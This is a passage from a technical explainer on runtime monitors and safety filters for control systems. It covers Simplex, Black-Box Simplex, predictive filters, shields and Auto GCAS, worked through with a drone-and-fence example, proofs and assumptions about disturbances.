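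The motor-speed row shows how weak the guarantee can be. All 18 violations came with a single step of warning, or 0.05 seconds. Until then, every check on the watch list had passed. This means that for each of the next ten steps, the monitor could find inputs that would keep the motor within its speed range at that step, but the controller chose different ones. A monitor that used the controller's rule might have predicted these violations much earlier.

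In the third set of tests, Chen and Sankaranarayanan kept the larger disturbances, widened the range of the inputs, and retuned the controllers to use the wider range. For the F-16, the range grew from ±1 to ±2, and all 100 runs were clean again, compared with 63 violations, 35 alerts and 2 clean runs before the change. The other six systems recovered in the same way. A monitor that only issues alerts can't prevent a violation, so the 63 violations must have disappeared because of the stronger control. The alerts may have disappeared for the same reason, or because wider limits make more states viable in the monitor's calculation.

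None of this tests the monitor on a learned controller. The controllers for each system shared one strategy and differed only in their settings. The pendulum controller adds up four measured quantities, each multiplied by a constant. The claim that the method works for neural networks rests on the derivation in the previous section.

### The recorded flight of 2019

Yoon and colleagues used data from a real flight of a Talon drone with a Pixhawk autopilot over the Pawnee National Grassland in the United States in the summer of 2017. The recording lasted about 4,500 seconds. They discarded the first 800 seconds, when the drone took off and loitered, fitted their model to the next 800, and tested the monitor on later parts of the flight. They estimated the average wind at about 3 m/s but did not record it in detail.

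They then drew 250 random straight fences through the recorded airspace and ran 30 monitors for each, with horizons from 0.4 to 12 seconds. A violation was any moment when the drone was outside a fence it had been inside one step earlier. An alarm counted as correct if the drone was outside the fence exactly at the end of that monitor's horizon. The monitors missed under 1% of the violations, and the false positive rate was under 0.3%.

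Those are good results for a method that ignores the autopilot, but a low miss rate is easier to get at the shortest horizons. At 0.4 seconds the monitor already has the command, so it has no future inputs to choose and only forecasts the drone's position. At 0.8 seconds one input is free, but with a limit of 2 m/s² it can move the drone by only 0.16 m. The difference between "can be saved" and "will be saved" becomes large only at longer horizons. At 12 seconds, the free inputs can shift the position by up to 135 m in either direction.

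The researchers also drew the fences after the flights, so the autopilot was flying its mission and made no attempt to stay inside them. This affects the false alarms in particular. When a drone is too close to a fence and too fast to be sure of stopping, and its autopilot has no reason to brake, it usually does cross, so the alarm counts as correct.

Compare three autopilots that fly the example drone at the same fence in still air, with the same monitor:

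- One ignores the fence. The monitor raises an alarm at 21.3 m, and the drone crosses.
- Another always starts full braking 18 m from the fence. The monitor raises an alarm at 21.3 m, and the drone stops 2 m short of the fence.
- A third starts full braking at 25 m. The monitor never raises an alarm, and the drone stops 9 m short.

The monitor's verdicts are equally valid for both autopilots, but every alarm is false with the second and none is with the first. The proof covers whether a verdict is true, not how often alarms precede violations. That frequency depends on which states the controller visits and what it does next, so the rates from the Talon flight may not hold for another autopilot, or for the same one after an update.

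### What a recording cannot show

Researchers can use a replay to test the plant model, by comparing each predicted position with the recorded one, and to see when the monitor would have raised alarms on that flight. They can't use it to directly test a "viable" verdict, because the verdict concerns a manoeuvre that the drone might never have flown. If the drone crossed the fence after such a verdict, researchers can't tell from the recording whether braking would have kept it inside.

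*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to compare what happens when a robot arm continues from the same state in different ways. The arms were controlled by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every 8 or 10 steps, then restored the saved states and ran them forward, over 128,000 times in all. In some runs the controller carried on. In others the arm first went through a scripted recovery, in which it froze, in some cases lowered and released what it was holding, and drew back.

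One model failed 66 times on a set of altered tasks. In 14 of these failures, continuing from at least one saved state had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. With the recovery script also available, the number rose to 34. A log of the original runs would record only the 66 failures. The monitors in this study predict failure and don't check viability, but the same procedure could test a monitor that does. A tester would restore the state at the moment of the verdict, apply the control sequence that the monitor found, and see whether it works.

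Operators can use ordinary logs to work out how many false alarms they can tolerate. If the response to every alarm is to stop and start again, each false alarm causes one unnecessary restart. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would have no net benefit if it also interrupted more than 2.0 to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The limit is low partly because failures were rare. It also depends on how much is lost in a restart, so a drone operator whose response is an emergency landing would need to recalculate it.

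### Telling the monitor a little about the controller

Chen and Sankaranarayanan, as well as Yoon and colleagues, suggest a partial remedy for missed violations, which is to restrict the monitor's search to inputs that the actual controller uses. These may be a smaller set than the actuators allow.

Suppose the example drone can brake at 2 m/s², but its autopilot never brakes harder than 1 m/s² because it carries fragile cargo. The worst wind reduces the autopilot's braking to a net 0.5 m/s², so the drone needs 64 m to stop from 8 m/s. A monitor using the aircraft's limits raises its alarm with 21.3 m left, when this autopilot can no longer stop in time even in still air. The alarm would come 5.3 seconds earlier, with 64 m left, if the monitor used the autopilot's limits.

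Removing inputs from the search is only a partial remedy, because an autopilot that could brake in time may still not do so. It can also only shrink the set of viable states, so the monitor will raise at least as many alarms as before, and some of the new ones will be false. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless write that the remedy partly addresses both missed violations and false alarms.

The narrower monitor also needs information about changes to the controller. If an update limits the autopilot's braking to 0.4 m/s², the worst wind is stronger than its braking and the drone might never stop, yet the monitor will still classify a drone 70 m from the fence as viable. The aircraft could stop from there if something braked at 1 m/s², but the updated autopilot cannot brake that hard. If the update instead allows the full 2 m/s², the monitor will keep raising alarms at 64 m, which is far too early.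 An adaptive controller might make such changes in flight without reporting them.

Both papers' experiments already include some of this narrowing. In the 2017 experiments, the monitor's input limits matched the range of each test's controller, and the 2019 limits came from the flight data. The monitor that had a low miss rate on the Talon flight therefore already contained some information about the Talon's autopilot.

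If a designer keeps narrowing the inputs until only one is left for each state, the monitor contains the controller's complete rule. It is then a monitor for question A, with all the difficulties of that question. In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis*, Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan later moved in this direction by estimating a vehicle's inputs from its observed motion.

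## How does a warning become a guarantee for any controller?

An alarm protects the drone only if something acts on it in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of defences for systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, therefore calls for a backup and a condition for switching to it, in addition to the alarm. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes the usual parts of a safety filter: a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, a monitor that checks each command the main controller proposes, and an intervention scheme that replaces the commands that fail. A short proof shows that a system with these parts stays safe under any controller.

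### Checking where the next command leads

The filter has to block any command that would take the drone out of the viable states, because intervening after the drone has left them would be too late. It therefore checks the state each command would lead to as well as the current state.

Take the drone 30 m from the fence, flying at it at 8 m/s, with a filter that acts every 0.4 seconds. For each proposed acceleration, the filter works out the worst state the drone could be in 0.4 seconds later, and compares the distance left with the v²/3 metres that the drone needs to stop:

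| Proposed acceleration | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | 26.60 m | 9.0 m/s | 27.00 m | refuse |
| +1.8 m/s² | 26.62 m | 8.92 m/s | 26.52 m | allow |
| 0 | 26.76 m | 8.2 m/s | 22.41 m | allow |
| −2 m/s² | 26.92 m | 7.4 m/s | 18.25 m | allow |

The current state is viable with 8.7 m to spare, but 0.4 seconds of full acceleration could use up that margin, so the filter blocks full acceleration and brakes instead. The filter does let the autopilot hold its speed or accelerate at up to about 1.83 m/s², because full braking would still work afterwards.

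### The proof

Let b(x) be the input that the backup controller chooses in state x. The designer needs a set of states V with two properties:

1. Every state in V is safe: V ⊆ S.
2. From every state in V, the backup keeps the plant in V whatever the disturbance does: b(x) ∈ U, and f(x, b(x), w) ∈ V for every w ∈ W.

Control theorists call such a set *invariant* under the backup. At each step the main controller proposes an input u. The filter applies u if u ∈ U and f(x, u, w) ∈ V for every w ∈ W. Otherwise it applies b(x).

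*Claim.* If x(0) ∈ V, then x(t) ∈ S at every step t, whatever the main controller proposes.

*Proof.* Suppose x(t) ∈ V. If the filter applies u, then x(t+1) ∈ V, because the check covered every disturbance in W. If it applies b(x(t)), then x(t+1) ∈ V by property 2. Since the plant starts in V, by induction it is in V at every step, and therefore in S, which contains V.

For the drone, V contains the states inside the fence in which the drone is either not approaching the fence or approaching it at speed v with at least v²/3 metres left. Full braking slows the drone by at least 1.5 m/s² in any permitted wind, so it covers at most (v² − v′²)/3 metres while its speed falls from v to v′. A drone that started with at least v²/3 metres left therefore still has at least v′²/3 metres left, so property 2 holds.

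The proof holds however u is chosen, even if an adversary who knows exactly how the filter works chooses it. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying safety gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. They still want some confidence in the main controller. With a very poor autopilot, the drone would stay inside the fence, but the backup would do much of the flying and the drone might never reach its destination.

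V can omit some viable states and still give the same guarantee, as long as it keeps the same two properties, but the monitor will then override the controller more often. The proof covers only the sampled times. Between samples, the drone could cross the fence by at most 5 cm, so the designer can move the fence in by 5 cm.

The claim doesn't specify when the main controller gets control back. Suppose the autopilot always proposes zero acceleration and the air is still. The filter accepts this at 30 m and 26.8 m from the fence. It rejects it at 23.6 m, because the drone could then end up 20.4 m from the fence at 8.2 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues call a filter *latched* if the backup then stays in control until some release condition holds. A latched filter that waits for the drone to stop would bring it safely to rest 7.6 m from the fence. An unlatched filter is also safe, but it returns control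 as soon as the state allows, here after 0.8 seconds of braking, and the drone then edges towards the fence, alternately coasting and braking.

### Why a few seconds of prediction are not enough

The filter predicts only one step, but its guarantee holds indefinitely because V contains only states from which the backup can go on forever. A monitor that checks viability over a fixed horizon has no such set. For example, Chen and Sankaranarayanan's one-variable plant passed all its checks for t = 0.06 but was still bound to leave the safe range soon afterwards. A filter built on those checks would have accepted every command until none could keep the plant within the safe range.

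The usual fix is to require that the predicted backup manoeuvre end in a set of states where the plant can stay, which Hobbs and colleagues call a *backup set*. For example, a car or helicopter can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that never meets its neighbour's. If the backup manoeuvre stays inside S for T seconds and finishes in the backup set, the state it started from is safe for all time. The set of all such starting states can serve as V, and it is usually much larger than the backup set.

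The designer can either compute V before the flight and store it, or simulate the backup manoeuvre from each new state during the flight. Storing V makes the check quick, but computing it becomes intractable for complicated plants or leaves a set much smaller than it could be. Simulation needs only one trajectory at a time when the model has no disturbances, and it works better in changing surroundings. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

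### What the proof takes for granted

The drone must start in V. Switching on the filter when the drone is 10 m from the fence and flying at 8 m/s would not help. Property 2 must also hold for the real aircraft, and whether it does depends on the plant model, the actuator limits and the disturbance set. If the sensors leave the current state uncertain, the check must succeed for every state the drone might be in. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this last problem for agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network, and restricts their actions in a way that allows for perception errors.

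The remaining assumptions concern the filter's implementation. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple, trusted part, that the trusted part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible.

Even a short delay in switching to the stopping controller can break the guarantee. Suppose the drone is 21.4 m from the fence at 8 m/s, just inside V, and the filter orders full braking. If the order takes 0.1 seconds to reach the motors and the drone holds its speed, it covers another 0.8 m. It then has 20.6 m left but needs 21.3 m to stop in the worst wind. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) bounds how long the system may take to compute a new safety certificate,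 but its proof still assumes that the switch to the stopping controller is instantaneous. A designer can avoid that assumption by including the delay in the plant model, which makes V smaller.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that its filter kept a wheeled vehicle safe in simulation, but that the real vehicle had dynamics missing from the model. The researchers added a margin by adjusting the prediction horizon, and the vehicle stayed within 1 m of its path in the reported runs. They chose the margin by trial, so the proof does not cover it. They suggest adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the verified model.

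A check that runs out of time is easier to handle. The filter can treat the timeout as a refusal and use the backup, which the proof already permits, as long as the backup was ready before the check began.

### Simplex: verify the backup

The Simplex architecture, which Sha set out in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, is the oldest of the well-known designs. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

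Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item, and they give it a time limit. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts it. The result is always correct, even if a person sorts the list in place of the fast program.

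In a physical system, nobody can tell whether a steering command is "correct" in the way that a sorted list is. Sha argues that it is enough to know that the simple controller can handle the state after the command. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha writes that the aircraft, under the normal controller, should fly within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

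Before such a system runs, its designers must verify the backup controller, the region it can handle and the switching logic. For a linear plant with linear constraints, they can compute all three with standard methods. No direct method exists for nonlinear plants, which has limited the use of Simplex.

### Black-Box Simplex: verify each plan instead

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for a verified backup controller. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) At each step:

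1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller, which may also be a neural network, extends it into a whole plan that begins with that command.
3. A decision module checks whether the plan is *permanently safe*, meaning that the plant stays safe against every disturbance if it follows the plan to the end and then repeats the last command forever.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
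5. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command.

The induction is now over plans instead of states. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start, the module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, and the plan that remains after its first command is carried out is still permanently safe. Even if the main controller and the backup are both wrong at every step, the plant finishes the last permanently safe plan.

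For example, when the drone is at 30 m, the autopilot proposes zero acceleration, and the backup adds full braking from the next step onwards. This plan passes, and the drone coasts to 26.8 m in still air. The autopilot then proposes full acceleration. The module rejects the new plan because accelerating before braking could leave the drone at 9 m/s with 23.4 m left, and it would need 27 m to stop. The drone instead starts the braking it stored 0.4 seconds earlier.

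A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The main controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a permanently safe plan available, the backup always finds such a plan when one exists, and the module accepts every permanently safe plan. In practice, an unverified backup will fail to find some of these plans, and the main controller may lose control for a step each time.

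### The robots and the simulated F-16s

In the first of two simulated case studies, robots start on a circle with a radius of 10 units and must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers made both controllers unreliable by cutting short their optimisation. With seven robots, the backup produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the robots followed the previous plan without colliding. With twelve robots, the module used a stored plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

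However, the module's test for permanent safety can accept an unsafe plan. It requires that when the plan ends and the robots fly on in straight lines, no two of those lines cross ahead of them. Two robots approaching each other on parallel lines half a unit apart meet this requirement but come well within the 1.7 limit. The test should have computed the distance at closest approach. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't cover this module because it applies only to modules that never accept an unsafe plan. No pair came too close in the twelve-robot run.

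The other study used a detailed F-16 model with 16 state variables per aircraft. The backup was a set of neural networks approximating ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had mostly analysed ACAS Xu with two aircraft, but in this study each aircraft ran it against all the others. The decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 ft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, with Black-Box Simplex |
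|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

Both values in the four-aircraft row are safe, although the change may look like a step backwards. The networks alone made the aircraft swerve widely, whereas the filter intervened only as much as the 1,500 ft limit required. With fifteen aircraft, the traffic formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

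These flights had no wind. The module simulated each plan only once, which can't prove that the plan stays safe under disturbances. Reachability calculations could account for disturbances, but Mehmood and colleagues describe them as currently intractable for nonlinear systems of this size. The checks may also be too slow. Their laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so a single such process would simulate fifteen at under four times real time, or about 7 seconds of flight per two-second step. The aircraft needed nearly a minute just to reach the middle of the circle. If checks ran out of time, the aircraft would remain safe by following their stored plans, but the main controller would be used less often.

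For the robots, which obey linear equations, the check did allow for disturbances, and it took about 2 milliseconds per plan. But a stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it can't keep the hovering drone between its two fences. The plan would have to end with a command such as "hold position", carried out by a feedback controller that had been verified in advance.

### Predictive safety filters: search for a plan that responds

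A predictive safety filter, developed by Wabersich and Zeilinger, solves an optimisation problem at each step to find the input closest to the proposed one after which a safe plan still exists. The optimisation produces the plan, so the filter needs no separate backup controller. At 30 m from the fence, when the controller proposed +2 m/s², the Simplex filter applied full braking. A predictive filter could apply +1.83 m/s², the largest acceleration that is still safe.

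The plan in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) also contains a rule for responding to disturbances, so it can handle the hovering drone. When the proposed input fails the check, the filter follows the plan from the last successful check. That plan keeps the plant within its limits for N steps under every disturbance sequence in the set, and returns it to the safe set by the end. The filter can then use the same plan again, so the guarantee holds beyond N steps.

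The designers must still establish the plant model, the disturbance set and the safe set in which the plans end. They don't need to prove that the optimiser will always succeed, because when it fails, the system follows an earlier plan.

Several other designs fall between this one and Simplex. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three that test commands against a given backup policy and a set in which the backup manoeuvre should end. One, model predictive shielding, checks whether a feasible backup trajectory would remain after the proposed command. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) presents a method that leaves the main controller's motion unchanged until a certified switching time, when a recovery mode takes over. The method needs an accurate model only of the recovery mode. This helps when a machine operates at its performance limits, where its dynamics are hardest to model.

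### Shields: remove unsafe actions from the menu

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it behaves almost randomly at first. Before training, the designers use a finite model of the surroundings, such as a grid of positions and a short list of moves, to compute which moves in each state could lead to a violation that no later move can prevent. The shield then blocks or replaces those moves.

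The same induction applies, with a table lookup as the check. The proof requires no assumption about the learner, so the guarantee holds from the first random move. Hobbs and colleagues note that much work on safe reinforcement learning uses a filter in this way during training. The difficulty is that the model is finite, so one cell of the grid may contain both a position from which the drone can stop and one from which it can't. The designers must treat any such cell as unsafe, or the proof fails.

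| Design | What designers verify in advance | What the filter checks at each step | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | the backup controller, the region it can handle, the switching logic | whether the next state is in that region | the backup takes over |
| Black-Box Simplex | the decision module, its plant model, one initial plan | whether the new plan is safe forever | the plant follows the last accepted plan |
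| Predictive safety filter | the plant model, the disturbance set, the set where plans end | whether a safe plan begins with the proposed input | the filter uses the nearest safe input or an earlier plan |
| Shield | the finite model and its list of safe actions | whether the action is on the list | the shield substitutes a listed action |

None of the four requires anyone to verify the main controller, and all of them require a sound plant model.

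### When the untrusted controller is a pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which rescued the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, is a safety filter in everyday use. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, describes the backup as a single fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system needs no model of the pilot and reacts in the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

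AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots since 2014, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. An undated Lockheed Martin page lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Before the system entered service, the laboratory's test programme recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. These results are good, but they aren't a proof, and a count of saves leaves out needless interventions and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

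Other operators evidently find them convincing. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reported that the Navy would begin fitting the system to two of its jets, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel's F-16s would soon receive it.

Pilots would soon stop trusting a filter that interfered with ordinary low flying. Auto GCAS limits this interference by starting the recovery at what AFRL calls "the last instant", which amounts to making V as large as possible. Starting so late leaves little room for error in the terrain map or the predicted path, but extra margin would mean more needless fly-ups. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, sponsored an evaluation of a similar system for light aircraft that measured both safety and needless fly-ups, under the names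 "protection" and "nuisance".

Unlike the filter in the proof, Auto GCAS lets pilots override it and depends on other equipment. Because of the override, it doesn't guarantee safety if a pilot keeps flying toward the ground. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea early in 2026, a former F-16 instructor said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that people should not simply blame its absence, because Auto GCAS gets its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails. Taiwan's jets had been waiting for the system because it needs digital flight controls to take over the aircraft, and theirs are analogue.

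### What a filter costs a controller that learns

A filter that keeps the system safe under any controller can still make some controllers perform poorly. An adaptive controller learns how the plant behaves by comparing its commands with their effects. If it commands +2 m/s² and the filter substitutes −2 m/s² without reporting the change, the drone slows down after a command to speed up, and the controller may adapt as if the actuator were reversed. The filter should therefore report the input it actually applied to the controller.

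Some adaptive controllers also need to disturb the plant on purpose, using inputs varied enough to reveal each of the unknown quantities they are estimating. Engineers call this condition *persistent excitation*. Near the boundary of the safe region, a filter may reject those inputs, but it can keep the plant safe without them. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a set of possible values for the unknown quantities and accepts a command only if it would be safe for the worst of them. As the estimates improve, the set can shrink and the filter can allow more commands. If the controller never varies its inputs, the filter may keep rejecting commands that are actually safe.

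A fault in the plant creates a more serious conflict. Suppose the drone's actuator really does reverse at 30 m from the fence, so that a command to brake makes it accelerate. An adaptive controller trying to slow the drone will at first speed it up. If the controller takes 0.7 seconds to notice the reversal, the drone is then 23.9 m from the fence at 9.4 m/s, and in still air it can stop with 1.8 m to spare. But a latched filter might detect the rising speed, take control after the first 0.4 seconds, and command full braking. With the actuator reversed, this trusted backup accelerates the drone through the fence, and the latch keeps the adaptive controller from regaining control and stopping it in time.

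The reversed actuator violated property 2, so this case does not contradict the proof. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, explains that Simplex protects against software faults, but a physical fault can change the plant so that the original design no longer works. The paper proposes a modified architecture to handle both kinds of fault at once.

Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studied this conflict on a simulated spacecraft. A learned controller that infers actuator faults in flight recovered from 97.8% of reversed actuators and 94.4% of actuators with altered strength, when the faults lay within its training range. A conventional controller that ignored faults recovered from none. Shojaei surrounded the learned controller with a shield that enforces nine formal rules. The latching version of the shield put the spacecraft into a safe-hold mode and kept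 it there, which could suppress even a controller capable of recovery.

Shojaei's remedy is a *recovery-deadline certificate*, which gives the controller time to adapt before the shield steps in. The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives limits from recorded cases. In the method's standard form, if there are 99 recorded recovery times, the deadline is the 95th shortest. A new recovery under the same conditions as the recorded ones then has at least a 95% chance of finishing by the deadline. A controller that has not recovered by then has probably failed to adapt, so the shield takes over. With the certificate, the controller remained autonomous 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught the cases that did not recover.

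Software called a model checker verified that the shield's predictor is sound. This verification applies to a model, so the guarantee also requires that the spacecraft behave like the model and that safe-hold work with the fault present. The deadline is valid only if faults in flight resemble the recorded ones. For faults beyond the training range, a retrained version of the controller recovered only 57 to 67% of the time.

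A deadline also limits time but not the distance travelled in that time. The example drone took 0.7 seconds to detect the fault and could still stop in time from 30 m. Starting at 25 m, it would have 18.9 m left when it detected the fault and would need 22.1 m to stop, so a shield that waited for the deadline would let it cross. To keep the guarantee, the shield would have to verify that the state will remain viable until the deadline under every fault it allows for.

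Listing those faults may be the hardest part. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby argues that any certificate for an adaptive controller on a damaged aircraft must rest on some assumption about the damage. Certification is in principle a standard problem if the assumption holds, but engineers have only simulations for damage outside it. Rushby considers it almost impossible to state a useful assumption, even for the loss of part of one flight surface, because that part may have come off cleanly or may still be flapping.

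## What must be assumed about the disturbances?

The proof that a filter keeps the drone safe under any controller covers only the disturbances in W. If the wind is stronger than W allows, the filter may accept a command whose effects no later braking can correct. Because the calculation leaves out the controller, the remaining assumptions matter more.

Three of the assumptions are about the disturbances themselves: how large they can be, how their values are distributed, and whether successive values are related. Three more are about what the controller can see before it acts, how accurately the monitor knows the state, and what the actuators can do. All six presuppose that the disturbances are *exogenous*, meaning that neither their values nor their probabilities depend on what the controller does. No monitor needs all six, since a worst-case monitor can do without the distribution and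 a probabilistic one without a hard limit on disturbance size.

### How strong the wind can get

The drone 30 m from the fence was viable because it could stop in 21.3 m against the worst permitted wind of 0.5 m/s². If the wind can really reach 1.0 m/s², the drone needs 32 m to stop and the verdict is false, even though the calculation was correct.

| Strongest tailwind | Net braking | Distance needed to stop from 8 m/s |
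|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 21.3 m |
| 0.75 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² | 25.6 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 32 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 64 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | 0 | the drone never stops |

The stopping distance grows faster and faster as the wind strengthens, because the wind counteracts more of the braking. An error in the disturbance bound therefore matters most for a plant whose actuators are only slightly stronger than its disturbances.

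If the wind goes outside W, the proof no longer holds, but the drone may still stop before the fence. From 30 m, it can stop in any steady wind up to about 0.93 m/s². A gust of 1.0 m/s² that lasts one second before the wind drops back to 0.5 would lengthen the stop only to 23.8 m, but from 22 m the same gust would carry the drone through the fence. How much an error in W matters therefore depends on how close the controller flies to the limit, which the monitor does not affect until it raises an alarm.

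W must also cover errors in the plant model, which in the worst case add to the wind. If the model's prediction of the drone's acceleration is off by up to 0.3 m/s², W must be 0.8 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes 26.7 m. Designers can't choose a very large W to be safe. With a bound of 2 m/s² and a long enough prediction horizon, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever the drone moved towards the fence, at any distance.

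### Whether the wind has the assumed distribution

Yoon and colleagues assume that the random part of each disturbance is normally distributed with mean zero, and they report that their flight data fit this assumption very well.

A steady wind that the model leaves out violates the assumption about the mean. For the drone 22 m from the fence in random gusts, the monitor certified a probability of 0.88 that braking would leave it inside at the fifth second, and the true probability was about 0.94. An added constant tailwind of 0.2 m/s² would be hard to notice in any single second because it is weaker than a typical gust of 0.25 m/s². But in five seconds it moves the drone ½ × 0.2 × 5² = 2.5 m, which is the entire margin. The true probability falls to 0.5, while the monitor still certifies 0.88.

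The shape of the distribution matters too, especially far from the mean. Yoon and colleagues fitted their model to 800 seconds of flight, or about 2,000 steps. A sample of that size contains around 20 values beyond the 99th percentile, enough to roughly check a claim about a 1% risk. It will probably contain no event with a probability of one in 10,000, so a monitor that certifies θ = 0.9999 on such data relies on the normal curve being accurate beyond the range of the observations.

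### Whether successive errors are independent

Suppose a monitor adds up 25 errors, one for each 0.4-second step over ten seconds, and each error has a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √25 σ = 5σ. A margin of 1.96 × 5σ = 9.8σ then covers the sum 95% of the time.

Wind doesn't behave like this, because a gust that pushes the drone east now will probably still be pushing it east 0.4 seconds later. Let neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, errors two steps apart 0.9², and so on. The variance of the sum is then

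σ² × Σᵢ Σⱼ 0.9^|i−j| ≈ 308σ²

where i and j each run from 1 to 25. The standard deviation is about 17.5σ instead of 5σ, and the old margin of 9.8σ covers only about 42% of cases. Each individual error has exactly the same distribution as before, so an engineer who checked only a histogram of the errors would find nothing wrong.

Yoon and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this mistake by predicting each error from the last few and assuming independence only for what is left over. In a simplified version they give, each position error along the x-axis is 0.57 times the previous error, plus 0.39 times the one before that, plus a new random term. The two coefficients sum to 0.96, so each random term eventually shifts the predicted position by 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 times its size. If the true sum were 0.98, the factor would be 50. A small error in the fitted coefficients can therefore make the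 margin far too narrow over a long horizon.

The same equations account for part of a steady wind, because a constant push shows up in the recent errors. Two seconds ahead, the model still predicts 86% of a constant error along the x-axis, but only 35% along the y-axis, where the coefficients are 0.49 and 0.27. It therefore predicts that most of the error from a steady sideways wind will soon fade.

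They also assume that the random terms in different directions are independent, but a north-westerly gust pushes the drone south and east together. For a fence that runs diagonally across the two axes, the worst case is equal, perfectly correlated errors, which make the combined standard deviation 1.4 times what independence implies. A margin meant to cover 95% of errors then covers about 83%.

A worst-case monitor has none of these problems because its margin already accounts for any sequence of gusts within the limits of W, in any combination of directions, including the same gust 25 times in a row.

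### What the controller can see before it acts

The hovering drone between two fences showed that a fixed control sequence can fail where a controller that corrects for the wind succeeds. A smaller plant makes it possible to say exactly how much the information is worth. Let

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where u and w each lie between −1 and 1, x starts at 0, and the safe range is −1.5 to 1.5.

No fixed two-step plan is safe. After two steps, x = u(0) + u(1) + w(0) + w(1), and the two disturbances can add anything from −2 to 2. That spread of 4 is larger than the safe range, which is 3 wide.

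A controller that measures x(1) before choosing u(1) can keep x between −1 and 1 forever. It starts with u(0) = 0, so x(1) lies between −1 and 1. It then chooses u(1) = −x(1), which cancels the first disturbance and leaves x(2) = w(1). It does the same at every later step.

| What the controller knows when it chooses u(t) | Smallest safe range it can guarantee over N steps (N ≥ 2) |
|---|---|
| only the starting state | −N to N |
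| the state one step late | −2 to 2 |
| the present state | −1 to 1 |
| the present state and the coming disturbance | 0 only |

Nobody can build the controller in the bottom row, but the second row shows a practical risk. If a designer computes viability for a controller that acts on the current state, and the sensor data arrive one step late, the monitor will wrongly classify the plant as viable in the range −1.5 to 1.5, when no controller can keep it there. This error cannot occur with a monitor that searches for a fixed plan, because following the plan requires no sensor.

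Control theorists express these distinctions as a game. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing viable states, one player chooses the control inputs and an opponent chooses the disturbances. The opponent's strategy assigns a disturbance sequence to every possible control sequence. The strategy is *non-anticipative* if the opponent can react only to present and past control decisions (*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, 2026), meaning that any two control sequences that agree up to some time receive the same disturbances up to that time.

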